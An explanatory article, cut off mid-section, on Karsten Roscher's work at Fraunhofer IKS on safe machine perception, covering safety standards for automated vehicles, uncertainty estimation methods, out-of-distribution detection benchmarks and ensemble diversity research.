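# Karsten Roscher on safe machine-learning perception and out-of-distribution detection

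## Who is Karsten Roscher, and what is the public case for safe machine perception?

Karsten Roscher is a computer scientist and engineer who heads the Industrial Sensing Systems department at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS, an applied-research institute in Munich. His field is machine perception, the part of an automated system that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of its surroundings. Cars that brake for pedestrians and factory robots that work next to people both depend on it. Neural networks perform perception much better than most earlier methods, but nobody can prove in advance that a network will label every image correctly. Roscher and his co-authors study how a system can detect such errors while it runs. Their work supports safety assurance, the structured, evidence-based argument that a system's remaining risk is acceptable.

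Roscher worked in communications before moving to perception. He studied computer science and electrical engineering at Ilmenau University of Technology, planning a career in the media industry, but became interested in data networking, according to a portrait in Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe Intelligence Magazin* (2022). In 2010 he joined Fraunhofer ESK, the institute for embedded systems and communication technology from which Fraunhofer IKS later emerged. There he worked on networked vehicles, using machine learning to keep real-time communication reliable in fast-changing networks. In March 2020 he took over the Dependable Perception & Imaging department at Fraunhofer IKS. His biography from SAE International, the engineers' association for which he teaches, lists the department's customers as the car, rail, industrial automation and medical sectors.

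Fraunhofer IKS's profile, *Karsten Roscher*, gives his present title. His department now works more on factory applications than on road applications. The institute's *Industrial Sensors* describes work on detecting people around robots that companies currently keep behind fences, and on inspecting products by camera when few images of defective parts exist.

### How a classifier can be confidently wrong

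Suppose a car's camera picks up an object on the road ahead, and the car has a fraction of a second to decide whether it is a person. The image enters the neural network as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Layer after layer of arithmetic combines these numbers into measures of edges, textures and larger shapes. The last layer produces one raw score for each class that the network has learned. If the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, the scores might be 5, 2 and 1. A final formula, the softmax function, turns the raw scores *z* into confidences between 0 and 1:

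confidence in class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here the result is 0.936 for pedestrian, 0.047 for cyclist and 0.017 for car. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the correct class's confidence on labelled examples.

Now a deer steps onto the road. The network has no class for deer, but the three confidences must still add up to 1. Softmax also depends only on the differences between raw scores, so scores of −5, −8 and −9, which might reflect a poor match with every class, give the same 0.936 for pedestrian. The deer is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike the training data, while ordinary pedestrians, cyclists and cars are in-distribution. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainties we can rely on* describes a similar case, in which a network trained only on dogs and domestic cats may label a jaguar as a domestic cat with very high confidence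 because it looks far more like a cat than like a dog.

Networks can also be overconfident about familiar objects. A network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8. Many modern networks are right less often than that. In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, a white paper from Roscher's institute, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues link this overconfidence to the growing size and complexity of networks, including some of the design changes that made them more accurate. Engineers can rescale the confidence scores to match accuracy, but the correction works only on data similar to the data used to fit it. Henne and colleagues report that calibration fails again when inputs differ too much from the training data. An attacker can also cause a confident error by changing an image in ways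 a person would often not notice.

On the road, such errors do harm in two ways. A network might fail to recognise a person in a costume or an unusual pose. It might also report an obstacle that is not there. Fraunhofer IKS's *Artificial intelligence in medicine* points out that a confident false detection can trigger emergency braking and create a new danger.

### What the standards cover

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of such a car's safety. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic components. A manufacturer has to identify those hazards and show that the design keeps the risk from them acceptably low. But the network can label a deer as a pedestrian even when the camera and computer work and the software does what its training made it do. ISO 21448,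 on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards of this kind. It concerns whether a system is adequately designed for the situation it meets, as Markus Strehlitz explained in the institute's 2022 magazine.

Neither document was written about machine learning, and Strehlitz described an international working group that had begun to fill the gap, led by Simon Burton, then research division director for safety at Fraunhofer IKS. Burton planned to start with the vehicle and determine how accurately an AI function must work for no accident to happen. The next steps were to consider the function's design and the choice of training data, and then the remaining errors. Burton assumed some errors would always remain, and wanted the standard to define measures that compensate for them and monitor the function in use.

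ISO published the group's document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. It names three sources of that risk: outputs that are not good enough, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The document concentrates on machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks, so a safety engineer who follows it still has to find a way to show how a given network behaves when something unfamiliar appears.

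All three documents are still changing in 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard, and ISO has listed it for revision since 10 February 2026. Since late 2025, Moritz Schneider, a safety expert at BMW, has chaired the ISO working group responsible for further developing ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. In an interview with Hengl in *Safety as a commitment to people*, he called the wider adoption and further development of ISO/PAS 8800 the next major step towards safe autonomous vehicles.

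### Roscher's case for models that doubt

According to his institute profile, Roscher's research aims to "teach the AI models to doubt". He combines monitors that check a model during operation with learning methods that stay reliable on small amounts of data. Doubt here means a measurable drop in a classifier's confidence when it is wrong. If two classifiers make equally many mistakes, the one that shows this drop is safer because the rest of the system can react to it.

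The fullest argument under Roscher's own name in the 2022 magazine is about data, with examples from factories and hospitals. Developers like to train on large, free datasets that are clearly labelled and balanced between classes, such as CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Companies rarely have such data. Their images may lack labels, show thousands of healthy patients but only a handful of sick ones, or be scarce because the product is made in tiny batches. Roscher writes that a general model soon reaches its limits under these conditions.

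Roscher offers three remedies. Experts can split a problem into parts, for instance by training one model to find cracks in a casing and another to judge whether a crack is plausible and critical. A company can deploy an early version and have a human expert correct its results, which are then used for further training. Or it can generate artificial images, for example by adding known defects to a product's computer-aided design model. Roscher advises caution here because artificial data can strongly affect a model's robustness. He also does not promise freedom from error, and writes that each company must weigh for itself how much residual risk is acceptable. That is reasonable advice for a manufacturer that might scrap a few good parts, but on a public road the people who bear the risk have no say in that decision, which is one reason for common standards.

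Roscher has made the case to safety engineers through an SAE International course, *Machine Learning for Safety Experts*, which he teaches with Philipp Schleiss, a Fraunhofer specialist in systems safety. The 13-hour course is for people who already have experience with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Participants learn to derive requirements for a learned function from the needs of the whole vehicle, find the function's insufficiencies, and judge whether a countermeasure works. The course treats machine learning as something that established safety practice can handle with additional methods. SAE's biography calls Roscher "a strong advocate for safe intelligence" and says he is active in German and European standardisation bodies. In February 2022, he and Burton spoke at an institute seminar on the role of standards in the future of AI.

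He is also the named contact for Robuscope, a free online tool for checking image classifiers. Fraunhofer IKS's *Robuscope* argues that accuracy alone conceals how errors are distributed. A quality-control network may be highly accurate and still make all its mistakes in one class. If it confuses two types of defect, the workpiece is still rejected, but if it mistakes a defective part for a sound one, the faulty part ships.

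A user uploads a file to Robuscope with the model's confidences for each test image and the correct answers, but not the model or the images. Robuscope reports which classes the model mixes up, how far the correct class's confidence exceeds that of the other classes, and how well confidence matches accuracy. It also shows how discarding predictions below a chosen confidence reduces both errors and correct answers. The user can add the model's outputs on distorted or OOD images, which the report treats separately.

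On *Robuscope*, the tool's official page, Fraunhofer IKS recommends at least 30 data points per class. That is enough to expose a gross weakness but far too little to support a safety claim. If a model gets all 30 examples of a class right, its true error rate on that class could still be close to 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The tool also can't reveal a failure on a kind of object that the user did not think to include.

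The Next Byte's *Karsten Roscher & The Need For Safe AI (Interview)*, a podcast episode made with SAE International, covered many of the same topics. Its chapter list includes the difficulty of detecting what an AI does not know, the drawbacks of benchmark-driven development, and how comfortable Roscher feels about using autonomous vehicles. The list does not include his answers.

### Building a safe system around an unreliable network

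The institute does not expect the network to become perfect. Its deputy director, Reinhard Stolle, told Hengl in *Bringing the best technology safely into the vehicle* that learned models are black boxes and that the task is to make their uncertainty manageable in the system as a whole.

One approach is to restrict where the vehicle drives itself. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?* explains the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated driving system. These conditions include weather, light, road type and surrounding traffic. A slow driverless taxi might serve only well-tested routes at certain times of day, and engineers can add conditions as new tests justify them. The vehicle must monitor whether it is still inside the domain. If it leaves, a level 3 automated car can hand control to the driver. A level 4 system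 cannot count on a driver, so the car slows down and finds a safe place to stop.

Inside the domain, the design has a learned path that interprets the scene while monitors check its inputs and outputs, and a conventional path that takes over when a monitor raises an alarm. According to the institute's article on Robuscope, the system can inform the user or switch to alternative algorithms when confidence is low. For person detection, the department adds monitors such as detectors for body parts. Outside Fraunhofer, Musau and colleagues used the same division for learned controllers. Their switching logic calculates which states the system could soon reach and passes control from the neural network to a separate safety controller if any of those states looks unsafe.

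Burton said in 2022 that some functions, such as recognizing pedestrians, are possible only with AI. A conventional fallback without a learned model must therefore attempt something easier, such as keeping its distance from any obstacle at all, slowing down or stopping. This makes the system safer but less useful, and every false alarm reduces its usefulness further. The fallback also starts only if the monitor detects a problem, so it never starts if the network assigns a score of 0.936 to the wrong class and no other check catches the error.

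### What an OOD detector adds to a safety argument

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, examined what detectors of unfamiliar inputs can contribute to safety assurance. The three work at the University of York and are not part of Roscher's institute. They start from the safety case, a documented chain of arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Its guarantees hold only within the operational design domain, so the system needs some way of detecting that it has left that domain.

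However, being outside the design domain is different from being out of distribution. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may not have learned the sign if the training images hardly ever showed it. Because of how developers set up the training, the network may also fail to learn a sign that is well represented in the data. A check on location or weather could catch the first problem but would miss the other two, which a detector working on the images themselves has to find.

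The world also changes after the car is sold. If a network trained by day has to work at night, the inputs change but the correct labels for them do not (p(*x*) shifts while p(*y*|*x*) stays the same). If a new kind of road user appears, the set of labels is out of date. Stolle gave the example of electric scooters, which a vehicle must recognise even if they were rare when it was developed. Hodge and colleagues argue that a system may need to respond differently to a blurred sign and to a sign it has not encountered before, and so needs more than one kind of monitor.

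A detector can supply evidence at several stages. During development, it can expose gaps in the training data, and its results can form part of the test a system must pass before release. In operation, it can alert a human operator or start the fallback, and a steady rise in alarms can show that the network needs retraining and the safety case needs revision. For any of this to count as evidence, the requirement on the detector must be measurable, such as a required detection rate for unfamiliar inputs at a stated false-alarm rate. A requirement for "robust OOD detection" is too vague for a developer to use.

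A good score on such a test does not measure safety, and Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat it as if it did. At 99% accuracy, a camera that delivers ten images a second would still yield six wrong results a minute. Whether those errors matter depends on what the vehicle does with the results. In a safety-critical system, missing an unfamiliar object is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but too many false alarms slow the system down and make the operator trust it less. Unfamiliar inputs are also not always dangerous. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should carry on under a black one, but a detector that compares whole images may raise an alarm. The detector must also be fast enough, yet Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

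The network's own uncertainty would be the easiest detector to use, since it needs no second model trained to recognise novelty. Hodge and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Adrian Schwaiger, Roscher and others to support their claim that the usual approximations of this uncertainty, including averages over several networks, are not sufficient for most safety-critical applications at runtime.

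## Can a neural network's own uncertainty reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A network cannot correctly classify an object whose class it never learned, so its uncertainty should be high whenever it is shown one. Earlier research on uncertainty had mostly concentrated on familiar images, where only wrong predictions should come with high uncertainty. Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra, Jens Gansloser and Roscher tested whether existing methods also give high uncertainty for unfamiliar objects in *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2020), the paper that Hodge and colleagues cite.

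### Uncertainty from noise and from ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty in a prediction comes from poor data. For example, motion blur can make an image fit a pedestrian and a cyclist equally well, and more training data won't sharpen it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Many different networks would fit the training images about equally well, but those images don't establish which network to trust on an unfamiliar object, such as a deer. More data would narrow the choice.

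A single network's confidences do not separate the two, but several networks can. Suppose four networks process the same image. If each gives 0.5 to pedestrian and 0.5 to cyclist, they agree that the image is ambiguous. If two give 0.99 to pedestrian and two give 0.99 to cyclist, the average is again 0.5 and 0.5, but now the uncertainty comes almost entirely from disagreement. For *M* networks with confidences *p*₁ to *p*ₘ and average *p̄*, the split is

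H(*p̄*) = average of H(*p*ₘ) + disagreement

where H(*p*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the confidence and largest when the classes share it equally. The total is 1 bit in both cases. Disagreement accounts for none of it in the first case and for about 0.92 bits in the second. The formula measures disagreement where it exists, but it does not make networks disagree about a deer.

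### Five ways to produce a confidence

Earlier in 2020, Henne, Schwaiger, Roscher and a colleague compared five uncertainty estimation methods on familiar images in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*. The paper shared the best paper award at the SafeAI 2020 workshop, where participants voted on a shortlist of five. Schwaiger and colleagues then used the same methods on unfamiliar images.

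The baseline is the network's highest softmax score, taken as it stands.

Monte Carlo dropout builds on a common training technique. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. The Monte Carlo version leaves dropout on after training. The same image passes through the network many times, each time with different units off, and the average of the outputs serves as the confidence. This approximates a Bayesian calculation, which would average over every possible setting *θ* of the network's parameters, weighted by how probable the training data *D* make it:

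p(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ p(*y* | *x*, *θ*) p(*θ* | *D*) d*θ* ≈ (1/*T*) Σₜ p(*y* | *x*, *θ*ₜ)

Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a large network, so *T* random passes stand in for it.

A deep ensemble replaces the random passes with separate networks. Engineers train several networks of the same design on the same data but start each from different random parameters, which tends to lead each to a different solution. Three such networks might give a deer confidences of 0.94, 0.15 and 0.40 for pedestrian. The average is 0.50, low enough for a threshold of 0.8 to reject the prediction. But if all three give 0.94, the average is also 0.94, and the ensemble does no better than a single network. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which introduced the method, reported promising results on unfamiliar inputs. On images from classes outside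 the training data, uncertainty rose much faster with each added network than with each added dropout pass, and Monte Carlo dropout still gave some of those images high confidence.

Learned confidence needs only one network, with a second output *c* between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm mixes the network's prediction *p* with the correct answer *y*:

*p*′ = *c* *p* + (1 − *c*) *y*

If the network gives the correct class a score of only 0.2, a *c* of 0.9 raises that score to 0.28, and a *c* of 0.1 raises it to 0.92. A low *c* therefore reduces the penalty for a bad prediction, but it adds its own penalty, −*λ* log *c*, where the developer sets *λ*. The network minimizes its total penalty by outputting a low *c* only on images it is likely to get wrong. After training, there is no correct answer to mix in, and *c* serves as the confidence.

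Evidential deep learning also uses one network, but drops the softmax function. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence *e*ₖ for each of *K* classes. With *S* = Σₖ(*e*ₖ + 1), the confidence in class *k* is (*e*ₖ + 1)/*S* and the overall uncertainty is *K*/*S*. With three classes, evidence of 27, 0 and 0 gives a top confidence of 0.93 and an uncertainty of 0.1. With no evidence for any class, each class has a confidence of one third and the uncertainty is 1. Unlike a softmax network's output, an evidential network's output can therefore show that an unfamiliar input, such as a deer, matches every class poorly, if the network produces little evidence for any class when given that input.

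### The benchmark on familiar images

Henne and colleagues trained a simple six-layer network and the much larger VGG16 on three public datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, with ten classes such as automobile, truck and dog; and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with 43 kinds of sign. They counted a prediction as certain if its confidence exceeded a threshold, and they introduced two rates:

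- remaining error rate = certain but wrong predictions / all inputs
- remaining accuracy rate = certain and right predictions / all inputs

Both rates are fractions of all inputs, including those the system discards. A network that discarded everything would have a remaining error rate of zero, but its car would always be in fallback mode, so the second rate has to stay high while the remaining error rate falls.

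Deep ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a threshold could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% if the developer accepted a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. The threshold would then reject about 23 of every 100 predictions, including 13 correct ones, and about one in 38 accepted predictions would still be wrong. On MNIST, the remaining error rate fell from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss of remaining accuracy, though Henne and colleagues warn that differences between methods on this dataset often amount to only a few images.

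Seven networks were enough for the ensemble, and five did almost as well. Monte Carlo dropout did worse, even with 100 passes. On VGG16 its passes hardly differed from one another, perhaps because such a large network had learned many redundant ways to reach the same answer. Learned confidence came second on CIFAR-10. However, Henne and colleagues ran it on VGG16, where it worked better, and mostly discussed the other methods on the small network, so the results are not fully comparable. Evidential learning did not train properly on the traffic signs, so they left it out there.

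The ensemble was also the best calibrated method on CIFAR-10. Softmax was overconfident, more so on VGG16 than on the small network. Learned confidence and evidential learning gave low confidence even to many correct predictions. Their low confidence reduces performance but gives the developer a wide range of usable thresholds.

This calibration does not hold for images from a class the network never learned, such as deer. The network has no chance of classifying such an image correctly, yet the highest of its ten softmax scores can never fall below 0.1.

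### Adding classes the network never learned

For the second benchmark, Schwaiger and colleagues trained VGG16 and two smaller networks, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet, on CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and NWPU-RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10, from a Belgian traffic sign dataset for the German signs, and from a different split of the same collection for the aerial scenes. The test is demanding because the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones in size, style and often subject.

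They plotted remaining error against remaining accuracy twice, first for familiar images alone and then for a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. An ideal method would make the two curves match, because it would discard every unfamiliar image. A third curve showed the worst case, in which the network discards no unfamiliar images.

An invented example shows how far the curves can separate. Out of 1,000 familiar images, a threshold keeps 855 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, so the remaining error rate is 1%. If the test also includes 1,000 unfamiliar images and the same threshold keeps 300 predictions on them, all wrong, the remaining error rate rises to 310 out of 2,000, or 15.5%, although the network performs as before on the familiar images. A stricter threshold might keep only 50 of the unfamiliar images. If it also kept only 455 right and 2 wrong predictions on the familiar ones,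 the error rate would drop to 2.6%, but the system would send more than half of all familiar images to the fallback.

Deep ensembles again did best, and evidential learning came close behind, now that the group had solved the problems with training it. Henne and colleagues reported in their white paper that every method still accepted a significant portion of the unfamiliar inputs unless the threshold was so strict that overall performance suffered greatly. Schwaiger and colleagues concluded that some unfamiliar inputs can be caught with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but that uncertainty alone is not enough for reliable detection.

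Evidential learning's good results are attractive because the computer must keep up with a camera, and the method needs only one pass through a network per image, while an ensemble of seven needs seven. However, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, analysed a wide class of evidential methods and concluded that they can do well on practical tasks despite quantifying uncertainty poorly. They interpret the methods as a kind of OOD detector. On this reading, the score may be enough to flag unfamiliar inputs, but it is not a reliable measure of what the network has yet to learn.

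### From small pictures to a road

The mixtures also limit what the numbers mean. If *π* is the share of unfamiliar inputs and *k* the fraction of them that the threshold keeps, then

remaining error on the mixture = (1 − *π*) × remaining error on familiar inputs + *π* × *k*

In the invented example, *π* is one half. If only one input in 100 were unfamiliar, the same network and threshold would have a remaining error rate of 1.29% instead of 15.5%. The detector would be no better, because each unfamiliar object would still have a 30% chance of being accepted. If the car met ten of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 97%. For this reason, Vasiliuk (2025), in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues against judging detectors by their average risk. The risk depends on how often outliers occur and how many inputs the model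 processes, and a single rare event can be harmful enough to destroy trust in the model. Vasiliuk proposes estimating the expected worst case within a limited number of inputs.

Classifying small pictures also leaves out much of what a car's perception system does. The traffic signs in the benchmark are already cropped, but on a road the system must first find each object. If it misses a deer, it produces no confidence score to compare with a threshold. It must also estimate where the object is, which adds uncertainty about position. The system receives many successive images of the same object, so it may have several chances to detect a mistake, or may repeat it in every image. The group was aware of these differences. The white paper presents both benchmarks as a way to choose methods for object detection, and the researchers chose deep ensembles.

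In a driving simulator, researchers can compare a network's uncertainty with how the vehicle behaves. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested whether uncertainty scores from Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles could distinguish safe driving from driving that led to a failure. The scores were calculated while a simulated car drove in conditions that included unfamiliar surroundings and deliberately introduced faults. This is closer to the evidence a safety case needs than the share of small images rejected, although a simulator differs from a real road.

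### Why confidence need not fall with distance

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that better training or a better approximation would solve the problem for a common type of network. Many classifiers consist of layers of weighted sums followed by ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region the raw class scores are a linear function of the input, *W x* + *b*.

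If an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, it can be written as *δ v*, where *v* is a fixed direction and *δ* is a growing distance. Beyond some distance, the line stays inside one region. The gap between the top two scores then normally grows in proportion to *δ*, and softmax turns this growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1 as the input gets farther from the training data. For example, if a two-class network's gap is 2*δ*, its confidence is 0.88 at *δ* = 1 and 0.99995 at *δ* = 5.

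Averaging several networks does not remove the effect. Each network's output settles at a fixed value along the line, so the average does too. The ensemble stays uncertain if the networks settle on different classes, but it stays confident at any distance if they settle on the same one. Its uncertainty far from the data comes from what the networks learned close to the data.

The proof concerns inputs that can move arbitrarily far from the training data, but pixel values are bounded, and a photograph of a deer may lie fairly close to photographs of pedestrians. The proof therefore gives no estimate of how many deer an ensemble will miss. It does show that a network's uncertainty does not necessarily grow as inputs become less like its training data.

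Some of the failures in the 2020 benchmark may come from crude approximations of the Bayesian calculation, but an exact calculation would not guarantee a working detector. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, studied infinitely wide networks, for which the calculation can be exact. Common network designs still did not reliably produce good OOD detection.

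### Are these detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that it is a mistake to build a detector from a classifier trained only on familiar classes. The classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, not whether any of them applies. The detector can therefore reject a familiar image that is ambiguous between two labels, or accept an unfamiliar image whose features clearly favour one label. For example, a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that separates the two animals.

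This happens because training rewards a network only for telling its training classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Separating the three classes did not require the details that distinguish a dog from a cat, and the network's internal features for the two animals overlapped heavily. A detector based on those features scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A network calculates its confidence from the same features, so a threshold on confidence cannot recover a difference that is missing from them.

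This also explains why an ensemble can fail. Its members start from different random parameters, but they learn the same task from the same images, so they may all ignore the same details. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles don't solve the problem, and neither does showing the network examples of outliers during training, adding an "unseen" class, or using larger models and datasets. They also observe that the plain softmax baseline is still competitive with the best methods on recent benchmarks.

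Their argument explains the result of Schwaiger and colleagues well, but it does not make uncertainty useless. Uncertainty is not the same as unfamiliarity, but a detector based on it can still be right fairly often, and the 2020 ensembles did catch some unfamiliar inputs. No alternative is perfect either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) analyzes theoretically when the task can be learned. Perfect detection is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Even if they never do, no learning method succeeds in some cases, however many examples it gets. Developers therefore have to make assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, and the safety case should state those assumptions.

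### Counting every failure

Li and colleagues want to know where an input comes from, but a car needs to know whether it can rely on a prediction, and the input's origin is only one part of that. An unfamiliar input can be harmless, like the black ceiling above Hodge and colleagues' robot. If the network mistakes an ordinary cyclist for a car, the error is dangerous even though nothing is out of distribution. Henne and colleagues made the second point in their benchmark, arguing that OOD detection cannot be sufficient alone because it does not cover mistakes on familiar inputs.

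Tests that score only how well a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar images can therefore favour the wrong detector. In another invented case, there are 9,900 familiar inputs, of which the network gets 495 wrong, and 100 unfamiliar ones. Detector A rejects 90 of the unfamiliar inputs but only 50 of the familiar errors, which leaves 455 wrong predictions in use. Detector B rejects 60 unfamiliar inputs and 350 familiar errors, which leaves 185. If both reject the same number of correct predictions, A scores better on the usual OOD test, but B protects better against errors overall. The 2020 benchmark avoided this problem by measuring the remaining error rate on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which counts both kinds of failure. The July 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* likewise considers OOD detection together with selective prediction,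 in which a system declines to answer when its confidence is too low.

A single total treats all errors as equally serious. Detector B misses 40 unfamiliar objects, while detector A misses only 10. If the 350 errors on familiar objects that B catches are mostly vans labelled as cars, and the 30 extra objects it misses include deer and overturned trailers, A may be the safer choice. To compare the two, a developer needs separate counts for familiar and unfamiliar objects, at a realistic rate of unfamiliar inputs, and an estimate of what the car would do after each error.

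## Do more varied ensembles and other runtime checks catch more errors?

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble will not recover details that all its networks overlook, so combining networks that make different mistakes ought to work better. Heidemann, Schwaiger and Roscher (2021), in *Measuring Ensemble Diversity and its Effects on Model Robustness*, tested whether a developer can build a more robust ensemble by measuring how much its members differ.

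### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose three networks label the same six images as pedestrian or cyclist, and each gets four right. Their majority vote is right whenever at least two networks are right, so its accuracy depends on which images each network gets wrong.

| Overlap of errors | Network A wrong on | Network B wrong on | Network C wrong on | Vote right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
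| None | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Complete | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 4 of 6 |
| In pairs | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 3 of 6 |

If the three networks make their errors on different images, the two correct networks outvote every mistake. If they all fail on the same images, the vote is no better than a single network. The vote is worse than any single network when the errors overlap in pairs, because on each of images 1, 2 and 3 two networks are wrong and outvote the third.

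Researchers have proposed many measures of this overlap. One is error consistency, which Filipiuk and Singh (2022), of the chip company NVIDIA, use in *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety*. It takes the share of images on which two networks are both right or both wrong, *c*_obs, and compares it with the share expected if their errors were independent, *c*_exp:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

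In the example, *c*_exp is 5/9. Any two networks score −0.5 if their errors never overlap, 0.25 if they overlap in pairs and 1 if they overlap completely. Networks whose errors overlap in pairs therefore count as more diverse than three identical ones, but their majority vote is less accurate. The score compares only two networks at a time, so it does not measure how often a majority is wrong on the same input.

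Deep ensembles average their members' confidences instead of counting votes, but members that confidently make the same mistake still outweigh the others. When an object is unfamiliar, every member is wrong, so diversity helps only if it lowers the average confidence.

### Choosing five networks out of twenty

For each task, Heidemann and colleagues trained 20 networks independently and compared all 15,504 possible ensembles of five. They tested how well each ensemble handled corrupted images, detected OOD inputs and estimated its own uncertainty. They repeated the comparison with different datasets and network designs.

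Ensembles trained under the same conditions differed significantly in robustness, most of all in OOD detection. A good published result for deep ensembles may therefore not hold for the next five networks a developer trains the same way, so a safety case needs test results for the ensemble that will run in the car.

Choosing members by these diversity measures seldom gave a more robust ensemble than choosing the most accurate networks. Heidemann and colleagues concluded that the selection could be improved considerably, and that more sophisticated measures might help. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Ensemble Accuracy by Revisiting Ensemble Diversity Metrics*, reported success with new measures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. However, they aimed for higher overall accuracy, which does not guarantee better detection of unfamiliar inputs.

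Differences in ability can also distort a diversity score, since a weak network disagrees with good ones by being wrong. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) audits ensembles of language models and therefore controls for their members' accuracy. With that control, ensembles whose members failed together more often tended to gain less from voting, although some estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

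### Would one larger network do as well?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues questioned whether diversity explains the benefits of ensembles. They separated disagreement between members from each member's own uncertainty, and measured disagreement mainly by the variance of the members' confidences rather than by entropy.

Abe and colleagues applied this to ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. As expected, members disagreed more on images from a shifted source than on familiar ones. But each member was also less certain about the shifted images. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and shifted images. Disagreement therefore gave hardly any warning beyond the members' own uncertainty.

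They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a common design for image recognition, with one wider network of similar performance. The ensemble and the wide network improved on a single ResNet-18 on mostly the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Across many models, accuracy on familiar images predicted accuracy on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks.

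This is strong evidence against treating the predictions of an ensemble's members as independent, but it does not cover every kind of unfamiliar input. The shifted images came from other sources or had effects such as blur and fog, but they still showed classes the networks had learned, so none of these tests included an equivalent of the deer. Abe and colleagues also still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a model, because training one large network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

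Rewarding disagreement between an ensemble's members during training helps when the networks are small, but it consistently makes ensembles of large networks, such as ResNet-18, perform worse. Large networks are already right and confident about most familiar images, so on those images a member can disagree with the rest only by becoming less confident or wrong. The added diversity does not make up for the lost accuracy. Members trained together can also learn to disagree on the training images but not on new ones.

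### Mixing different designs

Safety engineers often use different hardware or algorithms for the same job, so that a single cause is less likely to disable all of them. Filipiuk and Singh applied this principle to neural networks. They chose two convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbourhoods; two vision transformers, which relate each patch of an image to every other patch; and two MLP-Mixers, which combine patches in a simpler way. They averaged the networks' outputs in pairs and tested each pair on ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions.

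Pairs of a convolutional network and a transformer were the most robust on average. The transformers handled strong blur better and the convolutional networks handled contrast changes better, so a mixed pair had one member suited to each. Pairs with an MLP-Mixer had the highest diversity scores, largely because the MLP-Mixers made so many mistakes.

Abe and colleagues also tested mixed designs, drawing four networks at random from groups with similar accuracy, and found no robustness beyond what accuracy on familiar images predicted. Both results can be true, because Filipiuk and Singh did not compare their mixed pairs with a larger single network that was equally accurate on clean images. They also counted a prediction as right if the correct label was among the ten highest scores, which is too lenient for a car that has to act on one label. Mixing designs of similar accuracy is a reasonable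 precaution against corrupted images, but this experiment did not test it on unfamiliar objects.

### Looking at the features instead of the output

A classifier's last layer reduces its internal features, a long list of numbers, to one score per class, which discards much of the detail. Roscher and several co-authors therefore tested whether unfamiliar images have features far from those of the training images.

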